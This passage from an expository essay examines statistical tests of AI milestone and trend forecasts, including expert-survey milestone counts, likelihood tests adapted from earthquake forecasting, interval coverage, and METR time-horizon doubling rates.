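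Zhang and colleagues conclude that neither count differs significantly from the forecast. The conclusion holds, but their p-values, 0.95 for the 2016 survey and 0.84 for the 2019 survey, don't support it. Each p-value is the share of simulated totals at or above the real one, so a low value would show that respondents had expected too few milestones. In both surveys they expected too many, so the relevant figure is the share of simulated totals at or below the real one. The paper doesn't report that share, but it can be estimated from the dates the paper gives by which each milestone had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of arriving. Those dates imply a chance of about 17% that two or fewer milestones would arrive for the 2016 survey, and a chance of roughly a half that one or none would arrive for the 2019 survey.

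Passing this test is only weak evidence that a forecast was good. The 2016 survey has aggregate forecasts for twenty milestones, and the test would have rejected them only if AI had reached none of the milestones or at least eight. If the researchers' probabilities had all been twice as high as they should have been, the total would have been zero only about 11% of the time, so the test would usually have missed the error. For the 2019 survey, the interval includes zero, so the forecast would have passed even if AI had reached none of the milestones. Bray and Schoenberg similarly say that the earthquake tests have low power.

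The total also doesn't show that one of the two arrivals was a large surprise. In 2016, the researchers gave poker a little over a 50% chance of arriving by January 2022, but they gave Atari only about 6%, with a median date in late 2033. Angry Birds had about a two in three chance and didn't arrive. If it had arrived instead of Atari, the total would still have been two and just as consistent with the forecast, even though the forecast made that outcome far more likely. A likelihood test accounts for which milestones arrived.

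A recount would be more informative now than in 2022. The published dates imply that about eleven of the 23 milestones in the 2019 survey should have been reached by October 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 15 if the milestones are independent. A low total could now be grounds for rejecting the forecast, as could a high one.

### How the method of combining answers changes the result

The researchers' answers differed widely, so the expected number of milestones reached depends on how an analyst combines them. Zhang and colleagues had registered a plan to average the respondents' probabilities for each year, as Grace's team had done. They switched to the median of the curve parameters, citing evidence that the median produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. They also published dates calculated by the original method, but they report the comparison of expected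 and actual milestone counts only for the new one.

The difference is large. With averaged probabilities, a minority of respondents who expect a milestone very soon can raise its probability in the early years. For 2016, interpolating between the dates from the original method gives about seven expected milestones by January 2022, compared with 3.92. If seven are expected and the milestones are independent, the chance of reaching two or fewer is about 1%, so the test rejects the forecast.

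The team may have had good reasons for switching methods, and nothing suggests that it did so to get a better test result. But the same researchers' answers pass the test when combined one way and fail when combined the other. Because the test applies to the combined forecast, the method of combining answers has to be fixed in advance, along with everything else.

### When people disagree about what has been reached

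The number of milestones reached is also open to dispute. In the 2016 survey, researchers predicted when each milestone would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. In the 2019 survey, researchers predicted when it would be "achieved and made public". Zhang and colleagues changed the wording to make the forecasts easier to resolve, but they counted only published achievements for both surveys. For 2016, they therefore compared the number of milestones that researchers expected to be feasible with the number publicly achieved.

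A feasible milestone can be missed because nobody tries to reach it. Most winners of the Angry Birds competition have come from academic laboratories, which have less computing power than large companies. That may explain why the milestone was missed, although the competition's organisers suspect that current methods aren't suited to the game. Several language milestones may also have been feasible by 2022, but Zhang and colleagues knew of nobody who had tested recent models on them.

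In February 2023, an analyst scored 32 tasks from the 2016 survey and tried to allow for this. The analyst used the forecasts for about the start of 2022 but gave laboratories another year to carry out whatever was feasible by then. By this count, ten tasks had been reached, compared with about nine expected. The 32 tasks include all twenty milestones in Zhang's test, and the analyst judged that five of those had been reached: poker, grouping images of unfamiliar objects, transcribing speech, writing Python code and explaining moves in a computer game. This raises the total for Zhang's twenty from two, below the expected 3.92, to five, above it.

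Zhang's team counted two milestones for 2016, including Atari, which the analyst did not count. Without Atari, its total would have been one. The team's p-value of 0.9547 is the chance, under the forecast, of reaching two or more milestones, so the chance of reaching one or none was 4.5%. With a total of one, a one-sided test for excessive optimism would have rejected the forecast at the 5% level, but a two-sided test would not have.

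Other researchers challenged several of the analyst's rulings, and the analyst reversed two of them. The table sets out the arguments over seven of the twenty milestones.

| Milestone | Reason to count it | Reason not to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | Agent57 beat the human benchmark | The benchmark has 57 games, not all of them |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% on the European server despite limits on its speed | It didn't beat the very best players |
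| Write Python code to sort a list, given only a description and examples | OpenAI's Codex can write such code | Codex had seen sorting programs in training |
| Transcribe speech as well as a typical person, despite noise and accents | OpenAI's Whisper comes close to professional transcribers | In one informal check with noise and accents, it seemed worse than a typical person |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | ChatGPT did well in quick tests | Three bilingual people thought they were better at translating web pages |
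| Explain moves in any game that a machine plays well | ChatGPT explained its moves in chess and Scrabble | In the chess game, it began to make impossible moves |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks | A later chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, seemed good enough | A teacher gave two ChatGPT essays below-average marks |

The disagreement about Python is over what the survey meant by saying the system should be "given" only a description of a sorted list and some examples of sorting. The analyst took "given" to refer to what the system receives when someone uses it, but a critic thought language models shouldn't count because of what they learn in training. Another sorting task, on very large lists, caused a similar argument. The analyst cited a program that sorted up to a billion numbers over three times as fast as the standard C++ routine, and the critic accepted the ruling because that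 program isn't a language model.

The total for the twenty milestones is two if every dispute in the table is decided against AI, and nine if every dispute is decided in its favour. The 2016 forecast passes the test if the total is from one to seven, so it would pass on the strict reading and fail as too slow on the generous one. It would also pass on many readings in between. But the range of defensible totals is wider than the test's interval, and some of the rulings came from people who already knew how the forecast was doing. To prevent these problems, a forecaster would have to name the test, the standard of comparison and the judge for each milestone before the outcomes are known.

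### When milestones arrive together

Even if nobody disputed the total, the test would still assume that milestones are reached independently of one another, and AI milestones tend to cluster. A single product, ChatGPT, features in the arguments over three of the seven milestones in the table, and a general increase in spending on computing power could bring many milestones forward together.

Suppose a single common pace determines progress on all five milestones, whose probabilities range from 0.9 to 0.1. A computer can simulate this by drawing one random number between 0 and 1 for the whole list, instead of one per milestone, and counting a milestone as reached if its probability is above that number. Each milestone still has the probability the forecaster gave it, but whenever the hardest one is reached, so are the other four. The chance of reaching all five is therefore 0.10, up from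 0.0095 when each milestone has its own random number.

This is the extreme case, because the chance of reaching all five milestones can't exceed the chance of reaching the least likely one. In a milder version, progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the five probabilities are 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. If it is slow, they are 0.8, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Averaged over the two cases, they are still 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

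| How the milestones are related | Mean | Variance | Chance that all five arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 0.85 | 0.0095 |
| Fast or slow progress | 2.5 | 1.47 | 0.036 |
| One common pace | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.10 |

If all five milestones are reached, the test rejects the forecast under independence but not in the other two cases, where the tail probability is above 2.5%. An analyst who assumed independence would blame the forecaster's probabilities for a result that came from a shared cause. With one common pace, the test cannot reject the forecast whatever the total, because even the extreme totals, zero and five, each have a 10% chance. The five outcomes then provide about as much evidence as a single event.

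In general, the variance of the total is Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ) plus twice the sum of the covariances between pairs of milestones. A long list has many pairs, so even weak correlations add up. For n milestones with the same probability p and a correlation of ρ between every pair, the variance is np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. With twenty milestones and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 2.9 times as large as it would be if the milestones were independent.

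In the earlier example of twenty milestones with a 50% chance each, the test rejects a correct forecast 4% of the time if the milestones are independent. If they have a correlation of 0.1 because their shared probability varies from year to year (following a beta distribution), the test rejects the correct forecast about 26% of the time. With the same correlation, the test also no longer rejects the 2016 survey's forecast under the original method of combining answers. About seven milestones were expected, and the chance of two or fewer being reached rises from about 1% to about 10%.

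Nobody knows the real correlation between milestones, and it can't be estimated from the survey because respondents forecast each one separately. A positive correlation would widen the range of acceptable totals. Forecasts that passed the test under independence, like those Zhang's team tested, would therefore probably still pass, but forecasts that failed might pass too.

### How seismologists widened the range

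Earthquake counts, such as California's, also vary more than a Poisson distribution allows, which statisticians call overdispersion. Werner and colleagues adopted the negative binomial distribution for California, which results when the rate of a Poisson process is drawn from a gamma distribution. Its second parameter lets the analyst set the variance separately from the mean.

In the leaderboard example, a Poisson forecast of six records has a variance of 6, and twelve records are enough to reject it. With a negative binomial distribution that has the same mean and a variance of 12, the chance of twelve or more is 7.2%. The forecast now fails only if there are no records, or fifteen or more. The wider range prevents false rejections but also lets more bad forecasts pass. A forecaster who chooses the variance after a bad result can make almost any total acceptable.

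*Some reasoning on the RELM-CSEP likelihood-based tests* argues that a wider standard distribution is not enough, because no single distribution is right for every model. Its simulations show when the Poisson assumption fails. In one model, the earthquake rate declines on a fixed schedule after a large shock. The number test rejected that model in about 5% of simulations or fewer, as it should.

The high rates of false rejection described earlier occurred with a model in which each earthquake changes the chance of later ones. A forecaster can't know about earthquakes that will strike during the test period, and longer periods contain more of them. Some CSEP members suggested updating the forecasts more often, but the paper rejects this because the Poisson assumption would remain.

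Its own remedy is to simulate many complete earthquake histories from the model, count the earthquakes in each, and reject the model only if the real total falls outside the middle 95% of those counts. For the simulated Japanese earthquakes, this cut the rejection rate for the correct model from 40–50% to about 5% or less.

An AI forecaster could do the same by publishing a few thousand simulated futures, each listing which milestones arrive and when. In some, progress would be fast and many milestones would arrive together, while in others few would arrive. An analyst could count the arrivals in each simulated future and compare these counts with the real total. The analyst wouldn't have to guess how the milestones depend on one another, because that dependence would be part of the forecast being tested.

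## Testing the whole pattern of outcomes by its likelihood

The number of milestones reached can match a forecast even if AI reaches the wrong ones, as happened with Atari and Angry Birds in the 2016 survey. If those two outcomes had been swapped, the forecast would have given the result roughly thirty times the probability. A likelihood test accounts for this because it uses the probability the forecast gave to the whole pattern of outcomes.

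### How the test works

The likelihood of a forecast is the probability it gave to exactly what happened. If the milestones are independent, the analyst multiplies together pᵢ for each milestone that was reached and 1 − pᵢ for each one that wasn't. Taking natural logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log L = Σ [xᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is 1 if milestone i was reached and 0 if it wasn't. The result is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probability the forecast gave to what happened.

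A low likelihood isn't evidence against a forecast by itself, because any exact pattern is improbable when the list is long. Even a particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of only about one in a million. The analyst therefore needs to know what likelihoods to expect if the forecast is right. *Earthquake likelihood model testing* set out a procedure for RELM, which works as follows for milestones:

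1. Calculate the log-likelihood of the real outcomes.
2. Simulate a set of outcomes by drawing each milestone as reached or not reached with its forecast probability.
3. Calculate the log-likelihood of the simulated set under the same forecast.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 10,000.
5. Report γ, the share of simulated sets that score as low as the real outcomes or lower.

The share γ is the p-value, and the analyst rejects the forecast if γ is below the chosen threshold, usually 5%. As with the number test, drawing the milestones independently can cause false rejections if they depend on one another.

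In the earlier example, five milestones had probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose AI reaches the three least likely ones and misses the other two.

| Forecast probability | Outcome | Probability given to that outcome | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Not reached | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| 0.7 | Not reached | 0.3 | −1.20 |
| 0.5 | Reached | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.3 | Reached | 0.3 | −1.20 |
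| 0.1 | Reached | 0.1 | −2.30 |

The likelihood of the observed pattern is 0.00045, and its logarithm is about −7.7. If the forecast were right, the logarithm would average about −2.6. Only one other pattern is as unlikely, the same one but with the 0.5 milestone missed, so γ is 0.0009, meaning about nine in 10,000 simulations would score this low. The likelihood test rejects the forecast, but the number test doesn't, because a total of three has a 37% chance.

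The tests can also disagree the other way. If all five milestones are reached, the number test rejects the forecast, as the previous section showed. But that pattern has a likelihood of 0.00945, and all the patterns no more likely than it have a combined probability of 10.2%, so the forecast passes the likelihood test.

| Milestones reached | Number test | Likelihood test |
|---|---|---|
| Those given 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 | Passes (50% chance of three or more) | Fails (γ = 0.09%) |
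| All five | Fails (0.9% chance of five) | Passes (γ = 10.2%) |

The number test detects an unusual number of milestones reached, while the likelihood test detects an unusual amount of surprise summed over the milestones. When all five are reached, only the last two are surprising, so it makes sense to run both tests.

If every milestone has the same probability, the likelihood depends only on how many were reached. When that probability is 50%, all patterns are equally likely, so γ is always 100%. The forecaster in the first section who gave each of twenty milestones a 50% chance could therefore never fail a likelihood test.

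### Forecasts of dates

Many AI forecasters give a distribution over dates instead of one probability for a fixed deadline. Let F(t) be the forecast probability that a milestone arrives by time t, and let f(t) be the density, the probability per unit of time around t. A milestone reached at time t contributes log f(t) to the log-likelihood. One that hasn't been reached by the test date T contributes log[1 − F(T)], because all anyone knows is that it will arrive later than T or never. The total is:

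log L = Σ log fᵢ(tᵢ) over the milestones reached + Σ log[1 − Fᵢ(T)] over the rest

To simulate from such a forecast, the analyst draws a date for each milestone and treats any date after T as not reached.

It can be tempting to leave out the milestones that haven't arrived, since they have no dates to compare with the forecast. But this biases the result. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones an average wait of ten years, with the same chance of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already (an exponential distribution). After five years, four have arrived, at 1, 2, 3 and 4 years. The forecast implied 3.9 arrivals by then, so it has done well. To find the average wait m that fits the outcomes best, the analyst looks for the highest log-likelihood:

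- With all ten milestones, log L = −4 log m − 40/m, which is highest at m = 10 years. The 40 is the total waiting time so far: 10 years for the four that arrived and 30 for the six that didn't.
- With only the four that arrived, log L = −4 log m − 10/m, which is highest at m = 2.5 years.

Dropping the six unreached milestones makes progress look four times as fast as it was, because the remaining four all arrived within five years and every longer wait is excluded. It also means that an overconfident forecaster who expected all ten milestones within two years would not be penalized for the six that still haven't arrived.

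The likelihood used to score earthquake forecasts has a similar term for periods when nothing happens. To compute the log-likelihood that Bray and Schoenberg give, the analyst adds up the logarithm of the forecast rate at each earthquake and subtracts the total number of earthquakes forecast for the whole region and period. If the analyst didn't subtract this total, a modeller could improve the score without limit by raising the forecast rate everywhere.

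Dates cause another problem, because a density depends on the unit of time. A density of 0.1 per year is the same as 1 per decade, but their logarithms differ by 2.3. Changing the unit from years to decades therefore adds 2.3 to the log-likelihood for each milestone reached, which can change how simulated sets with different numbers of arrivals rank. Suppose none of the ten milestones had arrived after five years, an outcome the forecast gave a 0.7% chance. With densities per year, this outcome has the highest score of any, so γ is 100% and the forecast passes. Switching to densities per decade gives it the lowest score, so γ falls to 0.7% and the forecast fails.

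To avoid this, the tester can choose periods in advance, such as calendar years, and use the forecast probability of each period instead of a density. Alternatively, the tester can compare the real outcomes only with simulated sets that have the same number of arrivals, since a change of unit then shifts every score equally.

### Fixing the number of events

Comparing sets of equal size also stops a forecast from scoring well because it predicted too many arrivals. If every milestone has a probability below 50%, each arrival lowers the likelihood, so when fewer milestones arrive than predicted, the actual outcomes will score better than the forecast's simulations. Suppose a forecaster gives each of twenty milestones a 30% chance and none arrives. The expected number was six, and the chance of none is only 0.08%, so the number test rejects the forecast. But "none reached" is the most likely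 single pattern, so γ is 100%.

Earthquake forecasts are especially vulnerable because most map cells have a tiny expected rate. When Werner and colleagues tested their Californian forecast on past periods, γ was low whenever there were many earthquakes and high whenever there were few, so the likelihood test added little information to the number test. For 2004–2008, when there were fewer earthquakes than forecast, the log-likelihood was −172.8, and 97.5% of the 10,000 simulations scored that low or lower.

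They therefore proposed a conditional likelihood test, in which every simulated set has the same number of events as the real one. For milestones, the analyst can simulate as before and discard every set with a different total. Rhoades, Schorlemmer and colleagues (2010), in *Efficient testing of earthquake forecasting models*, offer ways to run the test without simulation. When there are few earthquakes, the analyst can calculate the exact distribution of scores by combining the distributions for single events, and when there are many, a normal approximation is enough.

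Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 40% chance each and ten others a 5% chance each. The expected number of arrivals is 4.5, but only two milestones arrive, both from the 5% group.

| Test | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number test (two or fewer arrivals) | 11.5% | Passes |
| Likelihood test | 9.0% | Passes |
| Conditional likelihood test | 0.5% | Fails |

The low total raised the likelihood enough to hide that the wrong milestones arrived. This becomes obvious with the total fixed at two, because if the forecasts were right, two arrivals would nearly always include at least one from the 40% group.

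The same thing happened in Italy. Werner and colleagues tested twelve forecasts on the ten earthquakes of 1998–2002. One failed the ordinary likelihood test, and four others failed the conditional test. The one that failed the ordinary test had forecast too few earthquakes, which made its simulated likelihoods too high, and it passed when the number was held fixed. One of the other four was the reference model for seismic hazard in Italy. It had passed the ordinary test because it forecast more earthquakes than occurred, even though the earthquakes that did occur were in places where it had given them a low probability.

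The conditional test ignores whether the total itself was plausible, so it has to be used together with a number test.

### When a few events decide the result

Log-likelihoods have no lower limit, so one very surprising event can outweigh many good forecasts. This happened to the three Italian models that nearly ruled out earthquakes in about half the map's cells. Two of them forecast around 10⁻⁸ earthquakes in each of those cells, compared with around 10⁻³ in a forecast that spread the same ten earthquakes evenly over the map. Both models failed the test of location for 1998–2002 because a single magnitude 5.4 earthquake north of Sicily occurred in one of these cells. For that event, each model's log-likelihood was about 11.5 units lower than that of the even spread. To make up the difference, a model would have needed twice the even rate in the cells where about seventeen other earthquakes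 occurred, but there were only nine others.

Taroni, Zechar and Marzocchi (2014), in *Assessing annual global M6+ seismicity forecasts*, tested three models that forecast large earthquakes around the world from 2009 to 2012, when there were about 90 to 110 a year. One model, TripleS, gave many cells a rate of exactly zero, and earthquakes struck such cells in three of the four years. The likelihood was then zero and its logarithm minus infinity, so the model failed automatically. To see how it did otherwise, the researchers replaced the zeros with 10⁻³⁰⁰, the smallest number their computer could represent. Each earthquake in one of those cells still lowered the log-likelihood by about 690. For 2010, TripleS had a log-likelihood of −2,649, compared with −615 and −540 for the other two models.

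Yet TripleS often forecast a higher rate than either of the other two models in the places where earthquakes occurred. TripleS came first in all four years under a betting score that limits how much a model can lose in any one cell. It is the best or the worst of the three depending on how much a few terrible forecasts should count against many good ones.

If an AI forecaster gives a milestone a one-in-a-million chance and it arrives, the log-likelihood falls by 13.8, compared with 4.6 for a forecaster who gave it 1%. The penalty is a fair judgement of that one probability, but it does not measure the quality of the others. Forecasters can avoid accidentally giving a milestone zero probability by setting a minimum beforehand, as Taroni and colleagues recommend for TripleS. Testers can publish each milestone's contribution to the total log-likelihood, so that readers can see whether the forecast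 failed because of one milestone or many.

### Why γ can't rank forecasts

Bray and Schoenberg's warning that p-values don't rank forecasts applies especially to the likelihood test. Suppose one forecaster gives ten milestones a 95% chance and another ten a 5% chance, while a second forecaster gives all twenty a 50% chance. Ten milestones arrive, eight of those given 95% by the first forecaster and two of those given 5%.

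| | Bold forecast (95% or 5%) | Even forecast (50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of arrivals | 10 | 10 |
| Likelihood of the outcomes | 2.8 in a million | 0.95 in a million |
| γ | 1.6% | 100% |
| Likelihood test | Fails | Passes |

The bold forecaster was on the right side for sixteen of the twenty milestones and gave the outcomes nearly three times the probability that the other forecaster did. The bold forecast still fails the test, because it implied only one mistake on average and there were four. The failure correctly shows that 95% was too confident, but it doesn't show that 50% was better.

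Taroni and colleagues found similar reversals with real earthquakes. A uniform forecast, in which an earthquake is equally likely everywhere on Earth, passed the likelihood test in all four years, whereas TripleS failed every time. They also built a forecast with hindsight by giving each cell half the number of earthquakes that had occurred there. Its likelihood was far higher than any real model's, but it failed both the number and likelihood tests every year. They concluded that seismologists should use consistency tests to find where a model needs improvement, not to reject it.

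*Validation of point process forecasts* (Heinrich, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) explains why vague forecasts do so well. It proves that γ is not a proper scoring rule. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true probabilities. With γ, they can expect a better score by spreading the probability more evenly than they believe is right, because the test rejects a forecast only when the likelihood is surprisingly low, never when it is surprisingly high.

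Their remedy is to make the test two-sided. Suppose a forecaster gives ten milestones a 70% chance and ten others a 30% chance, and exactly the first ten arrive. The one-sided test gives γ = 100%. But if the forecast were right, a likelihood this high would occur only 0.08% of the time, so the two-sided test rejects the forecast as underconfident. A forecast that gives every milestone a 50% chance still passes, because it makes every pattern of outcomes equally likely. The two-sided rule is also safer with the conditional test. In California, a two-sided version of the ordinary test would have rejected the forecast in quiet periods, when the likelihood was high mainly because there were few earthquakes.

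### Testing one part of a forecast at a time

A failed likelihood test doesn't show which part of the forecast was wrong. *Likelihood-based tests for evaluating earthquake forecasts*, by Zechar, Gerstenberger and Rhoades, describes separate tests for location and magnitude. In the space test, the analyst adds up each cell's forecast over all magnitudes, scales these sums so that they total the observed number of earthquakes, and runs a likelihood test on the locations alone. The magnitude test does the same for magnitudes, summing over all locations.

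In Italy, the space test was the most useful of the tests. For 1998–2002, four of the twelve forecasts failed the conditional test, and the space test showed that they were wrong about location, since all twelve passed the magnitude test. The magnitude test rejected no forecast on any test period of up to 57 years. Four forecasts failed it on a record of 106 years and 183 earthquakes, largely because they had given too little probability to the biggest earthquakes, including three above magnitude 7. Zechar and colleagues expected the magnitude test to have low power because most of the models use nearly the same distribution of magnitudes.

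An analyst can split a forecast of milestone dates in much the same way. The number test checks how many milestones arrived by the test date T. The conditional likelihood test checks which ones arrived, using F(T) as each milestone's probability. A third test checks when they arrived, using the density f(t)/F(T), which is the forecast for a milestone's date given that it arrived by T. In the example with an average wait of ten years, milestones that arrive within the first five years should take 2.3 years on average. The four that arrived took an average of 2.5 years, so their timing also fits the forecast.

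Running more tests also gives a correct forecast more chances to fail by luck. An analyst who ran four independent tests at the 5% level and rejected a forecast for failing any of them would reject a correct forecast 19% of the time. Real component tests overlap, so the actual rate would differ. Werner and colleagues suggest finding that rate by simulation. The analyst runs the whole set of tests on outcomes simulated from the forecast, then sets the thresholds so that the overall rate of false rejections is 5%.

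### Repeated tests, and tests of AI forecasts

Seismologists learn more from these tests by repeating them. In *EarthquakeNPP*, Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) tested daily earthquake forecasts for several parts of California. They used an approximate "pseudo-likelihood" because some of their models can simulate earthquake sequences but can't calculate the probability of a given sequence. Each day, a model simulated the next 24 hours 10,000 times. If a model is right, it should pass on about 95% of days, and its values of γ should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

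On a data set covering all of California, a standard aftershock model passed the pseudo-likelihood test on 97.6% of days, and two machine-learning models passed on 87.6% and 86.3%. On a data set for southern California, one of the machine-learning models passed on only 0.8% of days. With thousands of days to test, even moderate flaws in a model become visible. AI forecasters don't have a comparable number of outcomes to test against, because milestones are few and many take years to resolve.

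These tests evaluated AI systems that forecast earthquakes, not forecasts about AI. None of the studies of AI forecasts discussed so far ran a full likelihood test, though other studies may have. The team that tested the 2016 and 2019 surveys came close, but it used only the totals of its simulated outcomes. Calculating the log-likelihood of each simulated set would have taken one more step.

The result would have depended heavily on the disputed rulings. Atari contributes log 0.06, or about −2.8, to the 2016 survey's log-likelihood if it counts as reached, and log 0.94, or about −0.06, if it doesn't. In the number test, a dispute over Atari matters as much as a dispute over any other milestone, but in a likelihood test it changes the likelihood of the whole forecast by a factor of about sixteen.

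## Testing intervals and extrapolated trends

Many AI forecasters predict a quantity, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon, and give a range for it. An analyst can check how often outcomes fall inside these ranges and where each outcome falls in its forecast distribution. Extrapolated trends usually come without a range, so the analyst first has to work out how far off a sound trend forecast could be.

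### Coverage

Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated intervals. For 80% intervals, it should be about 80%. If a forecaster gives correct 80% intervals for twenty independent benchmark scores, four scores should fall outside their intervals on average. The chance of nine or more misses is 1.0%, and the chance of none is 1.2%. A two-sided test at the 5% level rejects the forecast in those cases and passes it with one to eight misses.

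A forecast whose intervals miss eight of twenty outcomes has a coverage of only 60%, but it still passes the test. If its true coverage is 60%, it fails the test 40% of the time with twenty outcomes and 84% with fifty.

Good coverage doesn't guarantee good intervals. A forecaster could reach 80% coverage by giving absurdly wide intervals four times out of five and an absurdly narrow one the fifth time. Counting misses also doesn't show their direction, so a forecaster can pass even if every outcome outside the intervals was above them.

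### Where outcomes land in the forecast distribution

If the forecaster gives a whole distribution, the analyst can use the probability integral transform, which converts each outcome into its quantile level in the forecast distribution. An outcome y becomes u = F(y), where F(y) is the forecast probability of a value of y or less. An outcome at the forecast's median has u = 0.5, and one that the forecaster gave a 5% chance of being exceeded has u = 0.95.

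If the forecasts are right and the quantity is continuous, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For any v in that range, u is at most v exactly when the outcome is at or below the forecast's v-quantile, which happens with probability v if the forecast is correct. Because this holds for every continuous quantity, the analyst can put benchmark scores and time horizons in the same histogram.

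The table shows what happens to the two end bars of a ten-bar histogram when the forecast and the truth are both normal distributions.

| Forecast | Outcomes in lowest tenth | Outcomes in highest tenth | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10% | 10% | Flat |
| Half as wide as it should be | 26% | 26% | U-shaped |
| Twice as wide as it should be | 0.5% | 0.5% | Humped |
| Too low by one standard deviation | 1% | 39% | Skewed, rising to the right |

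A U-shaped histogram therefore indicates overconfidence, and a humped one indicates underconfidence. A histogram that rises to the right means outcomes tend to be higher than forecast, and one that falls means they tend to be lower.

These shapes are hard to recognise in a small sample. With twenty outcomes and ten bars, any given bar will be empty 12% of the time even if the forecasts are right. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't use bars. For every v, it compares the share of outcomes with u at or below v to v, and it rejects the forecasts at the 5% level if the largest gap exceeds about 1.36/√n, where n is the number of outcomes. A forecast that is too low by one standard deviation produces a gap of about 0.38, so rejecting it takes about a dozen outcomes. A forecast that is half as wide as it should be produces a gap of only 0.16, so rejecting it takes about seventy outcomes. Counting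 misses of the 80% interval detects that the forecast is too narrow about 80% of the time with just twenty outcomes, because the main effect of narrowness is more misses.

All these numbers rest on the assumption that outcomes are independent. If one strong model sets six records, the histogram will look skewed even if the forecaster was unlucky only once.

Researchers have applied the transform to forecasts of technology costs. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared a generalised Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially with time, with Wright's law, in which they fall as cumulative production grows. Wright's law did only slightly better. In the vast majority of cases, forecasts from both laws missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so testing both on the same technologies provides little more evidence than testing one.

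### Uncertainty about a slope and about a future value

Analysts can easily add the wrong range to a trend. A confidence interval for the slope, like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, doesn't account for how far a new model may deviate from the trend, as earlier models did.

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the logarithms of twelve models' time horizons, with one model per quarter. For a new model at time t, the variance of the forecast error is

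s²[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here s is the standard deviation of models around the line, n is the number of models, tᵢ are their release dates, and t̄ is the average of those dates. The 1 in the brackets represents the new model's own deviation. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the height and slope of the line.

If s is half a doubling, the 95% interval for the slope is about ±0.37 doublings a year. A forecast for a model one year after the last, using only this uncertainty, would have a range of 1.3 times either way. The correct 95% range is about 2.8 times either way, and the narrower range would contain the new model only about 40% of the time.

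This formula also assumes that deviations from the trend don't last. If a model is far above the line this quarter, the formula predicts that the next will be back on it. In technology, though, an advance usually lasts, and later progress starts from the new level.

### How far technology costs have strayed from their trends

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, therefore used a random walk with drift. Let y be the logarithm of a technology's cost. Each year it changes by a fixed drift μ plus a random shock with mean zero and variance K²:

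yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

The forecaster estimates μ by averaging the last m yearly changes, then extends the latest value by τ years at that rate. The forecast error has two parts:

1. The τ future shocks add up. Because they are independent, the variance of their sum is τK².
2. The estimated drift is off by the average of m past shocks, which has a variance of K²/m. The forecaster multiplies this error by τ, so it contributes a variance of τ²K²/m.

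Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up to K²(τ + τ²/m). With five past changes (m = 5), the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead, 10K² five years ahead and 100K² twenty years ahead. Future shocks and the uncertain drift contribute equally when τ = m, and the drift contributes more at longer horizons.

The forecaster also has to estimate K. Doing so multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m = 5. It also changes the distribution of errors from normal to Student t, which has heavier tails.

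Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting, also called pseudo-prospective testing. They started with cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene and Japanese beer. For every possible starting year, they estimated the drift and volatility from the previous five changes and forecast up to twenty years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts.

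The errors grew with τ roughly as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted value. Shocks weren't independent from year to year, and one year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another, so deviations built up more than they would in a simple random walk. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter θ for this autocorrelation. With θ = 0.63, which implies a correlation of about 0.45 between successive yearly changes, the predicted errors matched the real ones well at nearly every horizon.

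Farmer and Lafond couldn't use standard significance tests because many of the forecasts overlapped, so they simulated histories for all 53 technologies, ran the same forecasting procedure on them, and compared the simulated errors with the real ones. The real errors were consistent with the model with θ = 0.63 but clearly not with the model with no autocorrelation.

Two choices weaken this result. Farmer and Lafond set θ to match the same errors they were testing. When they instead estimated θ from the cost records, they got 0.25, which the test rejected. They also selected the 53 technologies using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster at the time wouldn't have had, so a technology whose progress stalled early was less likely to be included.

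Allowing for autocorrelation makes a large difference. The cost of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year, with K = 0.15. A forecast based on 33 past changes gave a probability of about 5% that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013. Without autocorrelation, the same formula gives about 1.3%.

They also found that faster-falling costs were more volatile. DNA sequencing fell fastest, at 0.84 a year in natural logarithms, and its K was 0.83. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows by 1.93 a year on the same scale, more than twice as fast as any of the 53 costs fell. Their data therefore can't provide a value of K for time horizons, but they suggest that a steep trend isn't necessarily steady.

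### Testing METR's doubling times

METR has published several doubling times for the longest 50% time horizon of any AI system. Its first estimate, in March 2025, was about seven months. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, re-estimated 14 models and published new rates. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
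|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 196-day figure for the new tasks still relies on old estimates for pre-2023 models. A later section covers how the change of tasks affected the rates.

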